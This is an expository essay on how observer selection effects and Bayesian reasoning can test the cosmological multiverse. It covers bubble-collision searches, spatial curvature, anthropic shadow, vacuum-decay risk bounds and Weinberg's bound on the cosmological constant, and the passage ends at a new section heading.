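# Testing the Multiverse and Other Unobservable Hypotheses Through Observer Selection Effects

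## What the multiverse hypothesis says and why it can only be tested indirectly

In cosmology, the multiverse is a hypothetical large set of universes, or very distant regions, in which the physical constants take different values. These constants are numbers, such as the mass of the electron or the energy density of empty space, that physicists can measure but cannot currently derive from a deeper theory. Nobody has observed another universe, and on most versions of the hypothesis nobody ever could. The question is therefore whether measurements made in one universe can count as evidence for or against the existence of others.

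Some physicists think they can test the multiverse hypothesis indirectly. They calculate what a typical observer would measure if the multiverse existed, and compare the result with what astronomers measure in our universe. The value of this comparison depends partly on physics and partly on the epistemological problem of how to reason from evidence that could only be found where someone existed to collect it.

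The cosmological multiverse is a claim about what lies elsewhere in space and time. It is separate from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every measurement splits reality into branches, one for each possible outcome. Janssen (2026) notes in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics give identical predictions for all experiments, so no measurement can decide between them.

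### Where the other universes would come from

The hypothesis combines two ideas, eternal inflation and the string landscape. Inflation is a short period of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists place at the beginning of the observable universe, because it explains why space looks so uniform and so nearly flat. The energy of a field called the inflaton drove the expansion, and inflation ended when the field lost that energy. Kleban and Schillo (2012) write in *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* that the data require roughly 60 e-folds of inflation. One e-fold is an expansion by a factor of e, about 2.7, so 60 of them stretch every distance by a factor of about 10^26.

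In many models, inflation ends in some regions but not everywhere. Kleban and Schillo describe two ways it can go on forever. In false-vacuum eternal inflation, the field sits in a local energy minimum that is not the lowest, like a ball in a hollow halfway down a hillside. The energy density there stays constant as space grows, so space expands exponentially. Occasionally the field in a small region escapes by quantum tunnelling, crossing a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The region becomes a bubble of lower energy whose wall spreads outward at close to the speed of light. Inside the bubble, a period of ordinary inflation can lead to matter, galaxies and stars. Slow-roll eternal inflation does not require a barrier. The field rolls down a gentle slope while quantum fluctuations push it randomly up or down. Where these fluctuations are as large as the roll, they always push the field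 back up in some regions, which keep inflating.

*Collisions with other Universes* (Osborne, Senatore and Smith, 2013) explains that the bubbles never fill all of space because the false vacuum between them expands too quickly. If the volume of false vacuum triples over some interval and a third of the result turns into bubbles, twice as much false vacuum remains as at the start. The amount doubles again in the next interval.

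Eternal inflation on its own produces endless regions, but they might all have the same constants. The variation in constants comes from string theory, a candidate for a unified theory of gravity and quantum mechanics. Its equations appear to allow an enormous number of stable or nearly stable states of empty space, each with its own particle masses, forces and vacuum energy. Physicists call this collection the landscape. Tunnelling can carry a region from one state to another, so each new bubble may have different constants from the space around it. Given unlimited time, this process should produce even very improbable combinations of constants. Janssen notes that no experiment has verified string theory and that the multiverse does not follow from it with mathematical rigour, but he thinks that what physicists understand of the theory points to a multiverse.

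The expansion that produces the bubbles also prevents us from seeing them. In a space that grows exponentially at a rate H, two points a distance d apart separate at speed Hd. Beyond a distance of c/H, where c is the speed of light, the gap grows faster than light can cross it, so a signal sent from there never arrives. Inflation inside our own bubble adds a further difficulty, which Feeney, Johnson and colleagues (2010) point out in *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation*. This inflation came after eternal inflation, so it would ordinarily have stretched any imprint from outside to scales larger than the part of the universe we can see. The only good prospect for a visible imprint is a bubble that formed close enough to hit ours.

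### How evidence bears on things nobody sees

Plenty of ordinary science concerns things that nobody has seen. No instrument has visited the core of the Sun, yet physicists are confident that hydrogen fuses into helium there. Fusion produces neutrinos, particles that pass through the Sun almost unhindered, and underground detectors on Earth catch a few of them. From the late 1960s, a detector in the Homestake mine in South Dakota recorded only about a third of the number that models of the Sun implied. The shortfall arose because neutrinos change type on the way and Homestake could detect only one type, though an error in the models of the core could also have explained it. In 2001 and 2002, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which could detect all three types, found the expected total.

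The Homestake prediction relied on the assumption that neutrinos arrive as the same type that left the Sun's core. This is an auxiliary assumption, a further assumption that a hypothesis needs before it predicts anything observable. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption may be wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. Multiplying the odds held before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

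Suppose the rival to fusion is that the Sun shines by slowly contracting, a serious proposal in the nineteenth century that implies no such flood of neutrinos. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a detector will register a signal with probability 0.9 if fusion is true and 0.03, from stray background, if contraction is true. A signal then has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.03 = 30 in favour of fusion, so someone who began at 3 to 1 against fusion should end at 10 to 1 for it. If the detector registers no signal, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.97, a factor of about 10 against fusion.

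Now allow a 40% chance that neutrinos turn into a type the detector misses altogether. The likelihood of silence under fusion becomes

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.448,

and the factor against fusion drops from about 10 to about 2. The factor that a signal would give in favour of fusion also drops, but only from 30 to 18. Doubt about an auxiliary assumption weakens the silence much more than it weakens the signal, and this matters a good deal for searches that find nothing.

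Something travels from the unseen part of the Sun to the detector, but nothing reaches us from nearly all the universes in a multiverse. So the evidence has to be a feature of this universe that is more probable if the others exist than if they don't. The most direct candidates are physical marks left by the way our own bubble formed or by its collision with another.

### Searches for collisions with other bubbles

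If another bubble struck ours early on, the impact should have left a round patch in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the sky and dates from about 380,000 years after the hot early phase began. The patch would be slightly warmer or cooler than its surroundings and might have a sharp edge.

Feeney and colleagues made the first search for such patches, using seven years of data from the WMAP satellite. Their program picked out blobs of about the right shape, looked for circular edges, and then computed a Bayes factor for each candidate, comparing a sky with a collision at that spot to the standard model of cosmology. Eleven candidates remained after they masked the Milky Way. For each, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor was −3.8 or lower, so the data were at least about 45 times more probable without a collision. Strong collisions added to simulated skies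 gave logarithms of around +100, so the program would not have missed a strong one. The search set an upper limit, at 68% confidence, of 1.6 detectable collisions on average across the whole sky.

Four of the candidates scored higher than the team had expected from false alarms in its simulations, but improved filters did not lead to a discovery. *Hierarchical Bayesian Detection Algorithm for Early-Universe Relics in the Cosmic Microwave Background* (Feeney, Johnson and McEwen, 2012) again found that the WMAP data did not favour collisions, and set a limit of 4.0 at the stricter 95% confidence level. Osborne and colleagues then applied a statistically optimal test to the WMAP data and compared the result with 5,000 simulated skies, 48.6% of which gave a stronger apparent signal than the real sky did.

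*Spectral Variations of the Sky* (2015) made a more suggestive claim using a different kind of data. It reported excess emission in maps from the Planck satellite, WMAP's successor, at frequencies where light from hydrogen forming in the early universe might appear. A collision with a universe containing more ordinary matter than ours could explain the excess, but so could noise, dust or distant galaxies, and the claim has not led to an accepted detection. Cai, Zhang and Guan (2025) still described bubble collisions as "observationally unconfirmed" in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields*.

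The failure to detect bubble collisions counts very little against eternal inflation, because the theory's predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions. The number of collisions astronomers should expect to detect depends on how fast bubbles form and how long inflation lasted inside ours, since longer inflation leaves fainter marks. Feeney and colleagues say that no concrete model supplies these details. A version of the theory in which bubbles form fast and inflation was brief might have predicted several visible collisions, and the searches do count against that version. But if another version gives only a 2% chance of a detectable collision, finding none has a likelihood of 0.98 under that version and 1 under its denial. The Bayes factor is then so close to 1 that the result barely changes that version's probability.

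Detecting a collision would have shown that the underlying physics has at least two vacuum states and, according to Osborne and colleagues, would have hinted at a whole landscape of them. But one collision would not have revealed how the constants vary across that landscape.

Searches for collisions can still improve, but a better satellite would add almost nothing to the search for collision patches without a sharp edge. These patches show up only in the broadest features of the microwave sky, which are few, and WMAP had already measured them about as well as the single visible sky allows. Cai and colleagues propose a way around this limit. Distant clouds of electrons scatter the background radiation towards us, and the scattered light carries some information about how the sky looks from where the electrons are. They forecast that combining future microwave maps with galaxy surveys to recover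 one part of that information, the remote quadrupole, could tighten the limits on collisions by about a factor of ten.

### The curvature of space

According to the standard calculation, space inside a newly formed bubble universe should also curve negatively. In such a space, called open, the angles of a very large triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, while in a closed, positively curved space they add up to more. Cosmologists express the curvature as a number, Ω_k, whose sign is opposite to that of the curvature, so it is positive for an open universe and negative for a closed one.

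The inflation that follows the bubble's birth flattens the space. Guth and Nomura (2012), in *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*, give the relation as roughly

Ω_k ∝ e^(−2N),

where N is the number of e-folds. Each additional e-fold cuts the curvature by a factor of about 7, so two or three more than the minimum can take it from measurable to hopeless.

Slow-roll eternal inflation leaves no original curvature to find, because the expansion has erased it, and what remains comes from random ripples. Kleban and Schillo observe that ripples much longer than the visible universe affect the measured curvature and the broadest pattern in the microwave background to about the same degree. That pattern has a strength of around one part in 100,000. A curvature ten or more times larger would therefore be extremely unlikely. Their conclusions, which concern eternal inflation in our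 own past, come to this:

| Measured curvature | Slow-roll eternal inflation | False-vacuum eternal inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Open, Ω_k above 0.0001 | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Flat to within 0.0001 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Closed, Ω_k below −0.0001 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Guth and Nomura similarly conclude that a clear finding of positive curvature would exclude the eternally inflating multiverse "as currently understood", while negative curvature would indicate that our universe began as a bubble. Negative curvature would also be evidence against methods of counting universes that give extra weight to volume, since those methods favour long inflation and hence a flat space.

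Recent measurements mildly favor an open universe. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing between them as a ruler. *It's All 0k* (Chen and Zaldarriaga, 2025) discusses the result of combining DESI and microwave data, Ω_k = 0.0023 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard deviations from flat. The curvature would be slight, with a radius about seven times the distance to the source of the microwave background. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), which adds ground-based microwave data from the South Pole Telescope, reports 0.0027 ± 0.0012 for its fullest combination of data. One of its narrower combinations differs from flat by three standard deviations.

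If the central values were right, they would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation in our past and leave bubble formation viable, but I would not rely on these values.

The preference depends on choices in the analysis. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds a departure from flatness of 2.4 standard deviations, which falls below two with a different treatment of the microwave data. The preference also fades if dark energy, the cause of the present acceleration, is allowed to change over time. The Planck data alone had earlier suggested a closed universe, which has the opposite sign of curvature (*Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, 2026). The uncertainty in the DESI figure is still about eleven times the threshold of 0.0001. Chen and Zaldarriaga expect that a proposed successor survey could detect curvature of the size now hinted at with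 a significance of more than five standard deviations.

Even a firm detection of a closed universe would not conclusively rule out a multiverse of bubbles, because the link between bubbles and open space is itself an auxiliary assumption. Buniy argues in *Does string theory predict an open universe?* that, under plausible assumptions, the landscape makes universes like ours as likely to be closed as open. *Lorentzian Vacuum Transitions* (2020) argues that tunnelling may produce closed universes, which would reverse the prediction of an open universe that many had regarded as the landscape's most concrete general prediction. A flat result fits both kinds of eternal inflation, as well as inflation that was never eternal.

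### Observer selection effects

That leaves the values of the constants themselves as evidence, and we have to consider how that evidence reaches us. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, and all are longer than six inches. One hypothesis is that the pond contains no smaller fish, and another is that half its fish are smaller. If the net catches fish of every size equally well, the likelihoods are 1 and (1/2)^100, and the Bayes factor is about 10^30 in favor of the first hypothesis. If small fish slip through the mesh, a catch of only large fish is certain on either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the same catch carries no information about small fish.

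The magazine *Literary Digest* made a mistake of this kind in 1936, when it forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. It had taken addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, and so missed many of the poorer voters who favoured Roosevelt. (Many of the people it did write to never replied, which distorted the result about as badly.)

An observer selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because a place can be observed from within only if it has observers. For example, however rare intelligent life is, any observers who ask how common it is will find that it evolved on their own planet. The *Primer* concludes that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth does not help us tell whether such life is common or rare on similar planets, provided that both hypotheses make it likely to arise somewhere. Our existence does count against a hypothesis on which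 the whole cosmos would probably be empty.

The physicist Brandon Carter brought this reasoning into cosmology in his 1974 paper *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, which argued that what we can observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". He called this the anthropic principle but later regretted the name, because the principle isn't specifically about humans. He meant it to correct the habit, inherited from Copernicus, of assuming that our position cannot be special in any respect.

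One of Carter's examples concerns the age of the universe. Some physicists had noticed that the expansion rate matches a combination of constants from particle physics to within a few powers of ten, and had proposed exotic laws to explain why. In 1961, Robert Dicke pointed out that no new law was necessary. The expansion rate is roughly one divided by the age of the universe. Observers need heavy elements, which stars must first make, and they need stars that are still shining, so they should expect to find a universe about as old as a typical star's lifetime, which the same constants determine.

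Carter called reasoning about our location within the universe "weak" and reasoning about the universe's own constants "strong". On the philosopher John Leslie's reading, both amount to the truism that observers find themselves only where observers can exist. A truism may still help explain something. Bostrom, in *Anthropic Principles*, quotes Leslie's illustration of three groups of four lions that enter a wood, from which only eleven lions come out. It is a tautology that three fours make twelve, but it helps explain why one should stay out of the wood. Similarly, the truism about observers helps explain why our constants suit life, but only if many universes with different constants actually exist.

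We cannot infer from the truism alone which of the habitable universes we should expect to be in. Suppose that a multiverse theory puts 99 of every 100 observers in universes with a high value of some constant, and we measure a low one. Observers can exist at the low value, so the measurement is consistent with the truism and does not count against the theory. To give our measurement a likelihood of 1 in 100, we must also assume that we should reason as if we were randomly drawn from all those observers. This typicality assumption is substantive and disputed. Carter saw that we also need a rule that assigns probabilities to the universes before we can say what holds in most of those that can contain observers.

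## How conditioning on observers produces a prediction

Under the typicality assumption, the probability that we measure a given value of a constant equals the fraction of observers who measure that value. Physicists can therefore derive a prediction from a multiverse hypothesis once they can calculate that fraction.

We have to test a theory against what we observe, not just against the fact that someone observes it. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that if the world is big enough, someone makes every possible observation, and asks what could then count as evidence against a theory. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, illustrates the problem with a game of poker. Alice deals herself five royal flushes in a row. The probability of this in a fair game is about 10^−29, so we suspect her of cheating. In an infinite universe, some honest dealer certainly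 does the same, but this doesn't make Alice any less suspect, because our evidence concerns her hands in particular. Similarly, we know that this universe has the constants we measure, not just that some universe has them.

### The weighting formula

To make a prediction, physicists first choose which constants vary from one universe to another. Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005), in *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*, list 31 pure numbers that the standard theories require, 26 for particle physics and 5 for cosmology. Nobody can yet calculate what happens when all of them vary together, so physicists usually vary one or a few and hold the rest at their values in our universe. Aguirre, in *On making predictions in a multiverse*, considers this a strong assumption.

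The next ingredient is the ensemble prior, P(x), the relative frequency of universes with each value x of the constant, regardless of whether they contain observers. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, stress that physicists can in principle calculate this distribution from the multiverse theory, unlike the usual Bayesian prior, which is a degree of belief that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The ensemble prior describes what the multiverse contains, so a theory with a different ensemble prior is a different theory.

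Each universe then receives an observer weight, N(x), usually its estimated number of observers. Multiplying the two quantities and dividing by the total gives the share of observers who find each value. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Type of universe | Share of universes | Observers per universe (billions) | Product | Share of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
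| B | 9% | 1 | 0.09 | 8% |
| C | 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 92% |

Type C is the rarest kind of universe, yet a typical observer lives in one. In symbols,

P(x given an observer) ∝ P(x) × N(x),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, one divides it by its sum over all values of x, or by its integral if x varies continuously.

This is essentially the formula that Vilenkin gave in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, with civilisations in place of individual observers. Vilenkin counted civilisations over each universe's whole history because some universes may collapse while others are still expanding, so comparing them at one moment would mean little. He contrasted this method with the usual anthropic practice, which gives zero probability to values unsuitable for life and keeps the relative probabilities of the other values unchanged.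 In the table, that practice would remove type A and leave type B ahead of type C by 9 to 1, whereas weighting by observers puts type C ahead by about 11 to 1.

The prior and the weight must use the same unit. If P(x) is the share of volume in which the constant has the value x, then N(x) must be the number of observers per unit of volume. As Aguirre notes, calculations that use different units consistently should give the same final answer, although infinite ensembles make it hard to define the shares.

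Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If every universe in the table had a million times as many observers, each product and their sum would also be a million times larger, so the last column would not change. This helps because nobody knows how many observers a galaxy typically produces. Physicists replace N(x) with an observer proxy, such as the mass M(x) of stars that form. If each unit of stellar mass produces k observers on average, then N(x) = k × M(x), and k cancels.

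The cancellation works only if k is the same for every value of x. The usual argument for the cosmological constant, as Garriga and Vilenkin describe it, assumes that the number of observers per star hardly depends on the constant's value. This seems reasonable, since the cosmological constant mainly affects whether matter gathers into galaxies. The same assumption would be much less reasonable for the mass of the electron, which affects chemistry and how stars burn.

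The absolute number of observers matters only in whether there are any. Barnes splits the likelihood of our constants under a multiverse theory into the probability that observers exist somewhere and the fraction of them who measure our constants. With enough universes of enough different kinds, observers almost certainly exist somewhere, so the test depends on the fraction.

### A worked example

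Let x be a constant measured in units of our own value, so that we observe x = 1. Suppose the ensemble prior is flat above zero, meaning that intervals of equal width contain equal numbers of universes. A flat prior is often a good approximation even when the true prior is not flat. For example, if x can range up to a million but hardly any observers exist above 50, a prior that changes smoothly over the full range barely changes between 0 and 50.

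Suppose also that larger values of x make observers rarer, with

N(x) = exp(−x/s).

The number s sets how fast observers become rare. If s = 10, a universe with x = 10 has 37% as many observers as one with x near zero, and a universe with x = 50 has less than 1% as many. The total area under the curve is s, so dividing by it gives the probability density

p(x) = (1/s) exp(−x/s).

The probability that a random observer finds a value no greater than ours is the area between 0 and 1:

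P(x at most 1) = 1 − exp(−1/s).

For s = 10 this is 9.5%. Half of all observers would find a value above 6.9, so our value is on the low side. The result depends on s, which reflects assumptions about what observers need.

The typicality score summarises how far out in the distribution our value lies. It is the predicted probability of a value at least as extreme as ours, taking the smaller of the two tails:

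score = the smaller of P(x at most ours) and P(x at least ours).

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) defines the score this way, after averaging over the other constants that vary. In the toy case the tails are 0.095 and 0.905, so the score is 0.095. The highest possible score is one half, for an observer at the median of the distribution.

A score of 0.095 is not unusually low. If the hypothesis and the typicality assumption are both correct, observers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so 19% of observers score 0.095 or less. The real calculation for the cosmological constant has given a comparable figure. *The fate of baryons in counterfactual universes* (Oh, Peacock and colleagues, 2022) used a flat prior and simulated star formation, and found a 13% probability of a value no greater than ours.

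The ensemble prior can matter as much as the observers do. If the observer weight stays the same, with s = 10, but universes become more common in proportion to x, the probability of a value no greater than ours falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. If each factor of ten in x instead contains equally many universes, starting from a minimum of 0.001, the probability rises to 79% and the score becomes 0.21. We therefore can't tell whether x = 1 is typical from the needs of observers alone.

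### What one measured value can show

Aguirre argues that we can test a theory even though we have only one universe to measure. Suppose a theory gives one outcome of an experiment a probability of 0.99999999, and the experiment produces the other outcome. Most scientists would be reluctant to accept the theory, even if nobody could ever repeat the experiment. Repetition would let them become more confident, but one result can be strong evidence. Vilenkin argues that any single prediction may fail because our civilisation happens to be unusual, but if physicists predict many quantities in this way, only a few of the predictions should fail.

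However, a low probability does not refute a hypothesis by itself. Barnes gives the example of a burglar who enters the correct 12-digit code on the first attempt. If the burglar was guessing, the probability of entering that code was one in a trillion, but any other code was just as improbable, and a wrong one would not have surprised anybody. The correct code is suspicious because a rival hypothesis, that the burglar already knew the code, would make entering it almost certain.

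In the toy case, the multiverse hypothesis gives our value a probability density of 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.09. Consider two invented rivals:

- There is one universe, and x could have been anything from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability. The density at our value is 0.001, so the Bayes factor is about 90 in favour of the multiverse.
- There is one universe, and a deeper law restricts x to between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value in that range equally probable. The density at our value is 1, so the Bayes factor is about 11 against the multiverse.

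The multiverse hypothesis has a typicality score of 0.095 in both comparisons. A small score is a reason to look for a better hypothesis, but it is evidence against the multiverse only if some rival gives the measured value a higher likelihood. The final odds also depend on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The deeper law would need independent motivation, since anyone can invent a law that fits a value already measured.

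For the same reason, Barnes objects to preferring whichever theory puts our value closest to the peak of its distribution. This works as a rule of thumb if the theories were about equally plausible beforehand and their distributions are about equally wide. Otherwise it can fail badly. Suppose two theories predict bell-shaped distributions for some constant. The first is centred on the measured value and has a standard deviation of 100. The second is centred 1 away from the measured value and has a standard deviation of 1. The measurement is as typical as possible on the first theory, yet it favours the second by a factor of about 61, because the first spreads its probability over a much wider range.

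A multiverse theory may still be right even when a rival does better. According to *Anthropic reasoning in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, an untypical measurement is evidence only against the combination of the theory and the typicality assumption. *Confirming a Multiverse Theory* lists more components: a model of the multiverse, a rule for counting universes, a choice of which observers to consider, and an assumption about how typical we are of them. A physicist can respond to a failed prediction by changing any of these and keeping the rest, much as physicists explained the missing solar neutrinos by revising the theory of neutrinos and keeping the model of the sun.

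### The missing record of past catastrophes

The weighting formula applies wherever some histories lead to observers and others do not, even without a multiverse. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the same reasoning in *Anthropic Shadow* to study natural disasters. Geologists use traces such as ash layers and craters to estimate how often enormous eruptions and impacts occur. But our planet's record can never include an event that wiped out our ancestors, because we would not be here to find it.

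Their simplest model covers a single period, for example a million years. A supereruption occurs with probability P, and if it occurs, humanity survives with probability Q. They take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets in this situation, 500 have no eruption and all of these keep their observers. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. In the formula, the histories without and with an eruption have equal ensemble priors and observer weights of 1 and 0.1, respectively.

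In general, the true probability exceeds the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ)/Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about the frequency of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

They expect the bias to affect estimates that rely mainly on traces found on Earth, including some estimates for asteroid impacts, supereruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce this bias. Astronomers can count asteroids directly with telescopes, and they can use surveys of the stars around the Sun to estimate how rarely one would pass close enough to pull Earth out of its orbit. The Moon preserves craters much better than Earth does, but scientists cannot yet date many of them precisely.

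Ćirković and colleagues also plot Earth's known craters by size and age, and find none that are both very large and recent. I put little weight on this gap, because very large impacts are so rare that we should expect few or none in a short recent period even without a selection effect.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that we should correct our estimates upwards. On this view, our long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and it cancels the bias. To see how, suppose that Earth has passed through 11 periods with one eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Compare a true rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11, which matches the record:

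| Evidence | Likelihood if the rate is 1/2 | Likelihood if the rate is 1/11 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 for the low rate |
| One eruption on record, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 for the high rate |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 72 for the low rate |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Survivors should expect to find a short list of eruptions even if eruptions are common. But survival is so improbable at the high rate that the evidence as a whole favours the low rate. In the last row, the eruption's deadliness doesn't affect the Bayes factor, because the survival probability of 0.1 multiplies both likelihoods and cancels.

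So the disagreement is about whether we may use the first row. The weighting formula leaves it out, because it normalises the probabilities separately for each hypothesis. A hypothesis is therefore not penalised for implying that 99.9% of planets lose their observers, as long as some planets keep theirs. Thomas compares this with a study of ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have all reached the age of 100. Their survival is strong evidence that the diet is healthy if the researcher picked them at random when they were young, but almost no evidence about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

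Thomas thinks that Earth is like the group picked when young. A Martian in no danger from Earth's eruptions could treat Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. A human can know everything the Martian knows about both planets, and Thomas argues that the fact "I am the human" is irrelevant to the rate of eruptions. One could reply that the Martian had a reason to watch Earth whether or not it survived, whereas we consider Earth only because we live here. If there are many planets, someone will find themselves on a surviving one whether eruptions are common or rare. Thomas acknowledges that the full analysis depends on contested questions about how to reason from one's own existence and location. The factor of 5.5 is therefore a sound correction only if we have a reason not to count survival as evidence.

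### Earth's formation date and the risk of vacuum decay

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to estimate, without using our survival as evidence, the risk of disasters that nobody survives. The hardest case is vacuum decay. The space around us may be a false vacuum, and a bubble of lower energy forming in it would destroy everything in its path. Some people feared that particle accelerators might trigger such a bubble.

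Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that this argument ignores the selection effect. Observers exist only where vacuum decay has not yet happened, however often it occurs. Tegmark and Bostrom write that our survival does not seem to rule out even decay that sterilises a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years.

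For some other disasters, we can look at places whose destruction would not have killed us. In the past 4.6 billion years, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. This method fails for vacuum decay because the bubble travels at the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy another planet before it reached us.

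Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date when Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. A region then survives until a time t after the Big Bang with probability exp(−t/τ). Let f(t_p) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t_p, which they take from earlier simulations, and let t_o be the further time before observers appear. The share of observers whose planet formed at t_p is proportional to

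f(t_p) × exp(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = f(t_p) × exp(−t_p/τ) × exp(−t_o/τ).

The first factor is the ensemble prior, and the exponentials are the observer weight. Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but if that time does not depend on when the planet formed, the last factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels.

If vacuum decay is frequent, most observers should therefore live on planets that formed early. With τ at 1 billion years, a planet that formed 3 billion years before Earth has about 20 times Earth's weight. But Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the probability that a random observer's planet formed at least that late, for different values of τ, and found that it drops below these levels:

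| Probability of forming as late as Earth or later | Resulting bound on τ |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 2.5 billion years |
| 1% | more than 1.6 billion years |
| 0.1% | more than 1.1 billion years |

Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that such disasters strike a given place at most about once per billion years. The small tail probability counts as evidence here because a clear rival hypothesis, a longer τ, makes a late formation date more probable. The exact numbers depend on simulations of planet formation, which they think could shift the results by about 20%.

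The argument does not work for every kind of disaster, as Kent explains in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive for the next 4 billion years as one that formed early, so we cannot infer the rate from its formation date. The factor exp(−t_p/τ) belongs in the formula only if the disaster would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay meets this condition, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date only for that case.

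Their bound for accelerators is less secure. They infer an annual risk below one in a trillion from a Brookhaven National Laboratory safety report, according to which natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Kent replies that under sufficiently conservative assumptions the report supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion.

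If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, we can bound τ without using Earth's formation date. Our region has lasted 13.7 billion years, which has a probability below 5% unless τ is at least about 4.5 billion years. This bound is stronger than the 2.5 billion years Tegmark and Bostrom obtained at the same confidence level. Both approaches give an annual risk of vacuum decay below one in a billion, so the dispute matters more in practice for estimates of supereruptions and other disasters that some observers survive.

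## The predicted value of the cosmological constant

The best-known prediction from a multiverse theory concerns the cosmological constant Λ, the energy density of empty space. A positive Λ makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Physicists were trying to explain why Λ is so small long before they knew it was not zero.

Quantum theory implies that empty space has energy, because every field fluctuates even in its lowest-energy state. Physicists estimate the total by adding up the energy of these fluctuations, up to the highest energy at which they trust their theories. *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (Bousso, 2007) puts the result 60 to 120 orders of magnitude above what observations allow, depending on where the sum stops. Fluctuations of the electron field up to 1 MeV, roughly the energy of a gamma ray from a radioactive nucleus, would be enough to curl space to a size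 of about a million kilometres, less than three times the distance to the Moon.

Einstein's equations contain their own constant, which could have the opposite sign and cancel the quantum contribution. But in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, the particle physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) estimated that the two would have to cancel to 56 decimal places.

It is also hard to find a process that could have removed the excess energy. Such a process would have to respond to Λ through gravity, because the other forces depend only on differences in energy. When the first atomic nuclei formed, the energy density of radiation was about 10^35 times today's value of Λ. As Bousso points out, gravity was then responding almost entirely to the radiation, so nothing could have adjusted Λ to anywhere close to the required accuracy.

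### Weinberg's upper bound

Weinberg suggested another kind of explanation in 1987, in *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*. Suppose that Λ varies across a multiverse and is enormous almost everywhere. Observers will still measure a small value if they can exist only where Λ is small.

The limit comes from the way galaxies form. Matter in the early universe was almost evenly spread, but slightly denser regions attracted more matter until they collapsed under their own gravity. Each time the expansion of the universe doubles all distances, the density of matter falls by a factor of eight, but the energy density of empty space stays the same, so Λ eventually dominates. The accelerating expansion then pulls matter apart faster than gravity can gather it. Galaxies that have already formed survive, but hardly any new ones form. If Λ had dominated before the first galaxies formed, no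 galaxies would ever have formed.

Astronomers date galaxies by their redshift, z. Distances in the universe have grown by a factor of 1 + z since the light left the galaxy, so matter was then denser by a factor of (1 + z)³. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, write the bound as

Λ ≲ (1 + z)³ × ρ,

where ρ is the present density of matter and z is the redshift of the earliest galaxies. In the 1990s, astronomers knew of galaxies at a redshift of about 4, which gives a bound of about 5³ = 125 times the present density of matter. They have since found small galaxies that formed earlier, and these raise the bound.

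A large negative Λ would also prevent observers, because the universe would stop expanding and collapse before life had time to evolve. Most calculations of the typical value leave out negative values.

### Why the ensemble prior may be flat

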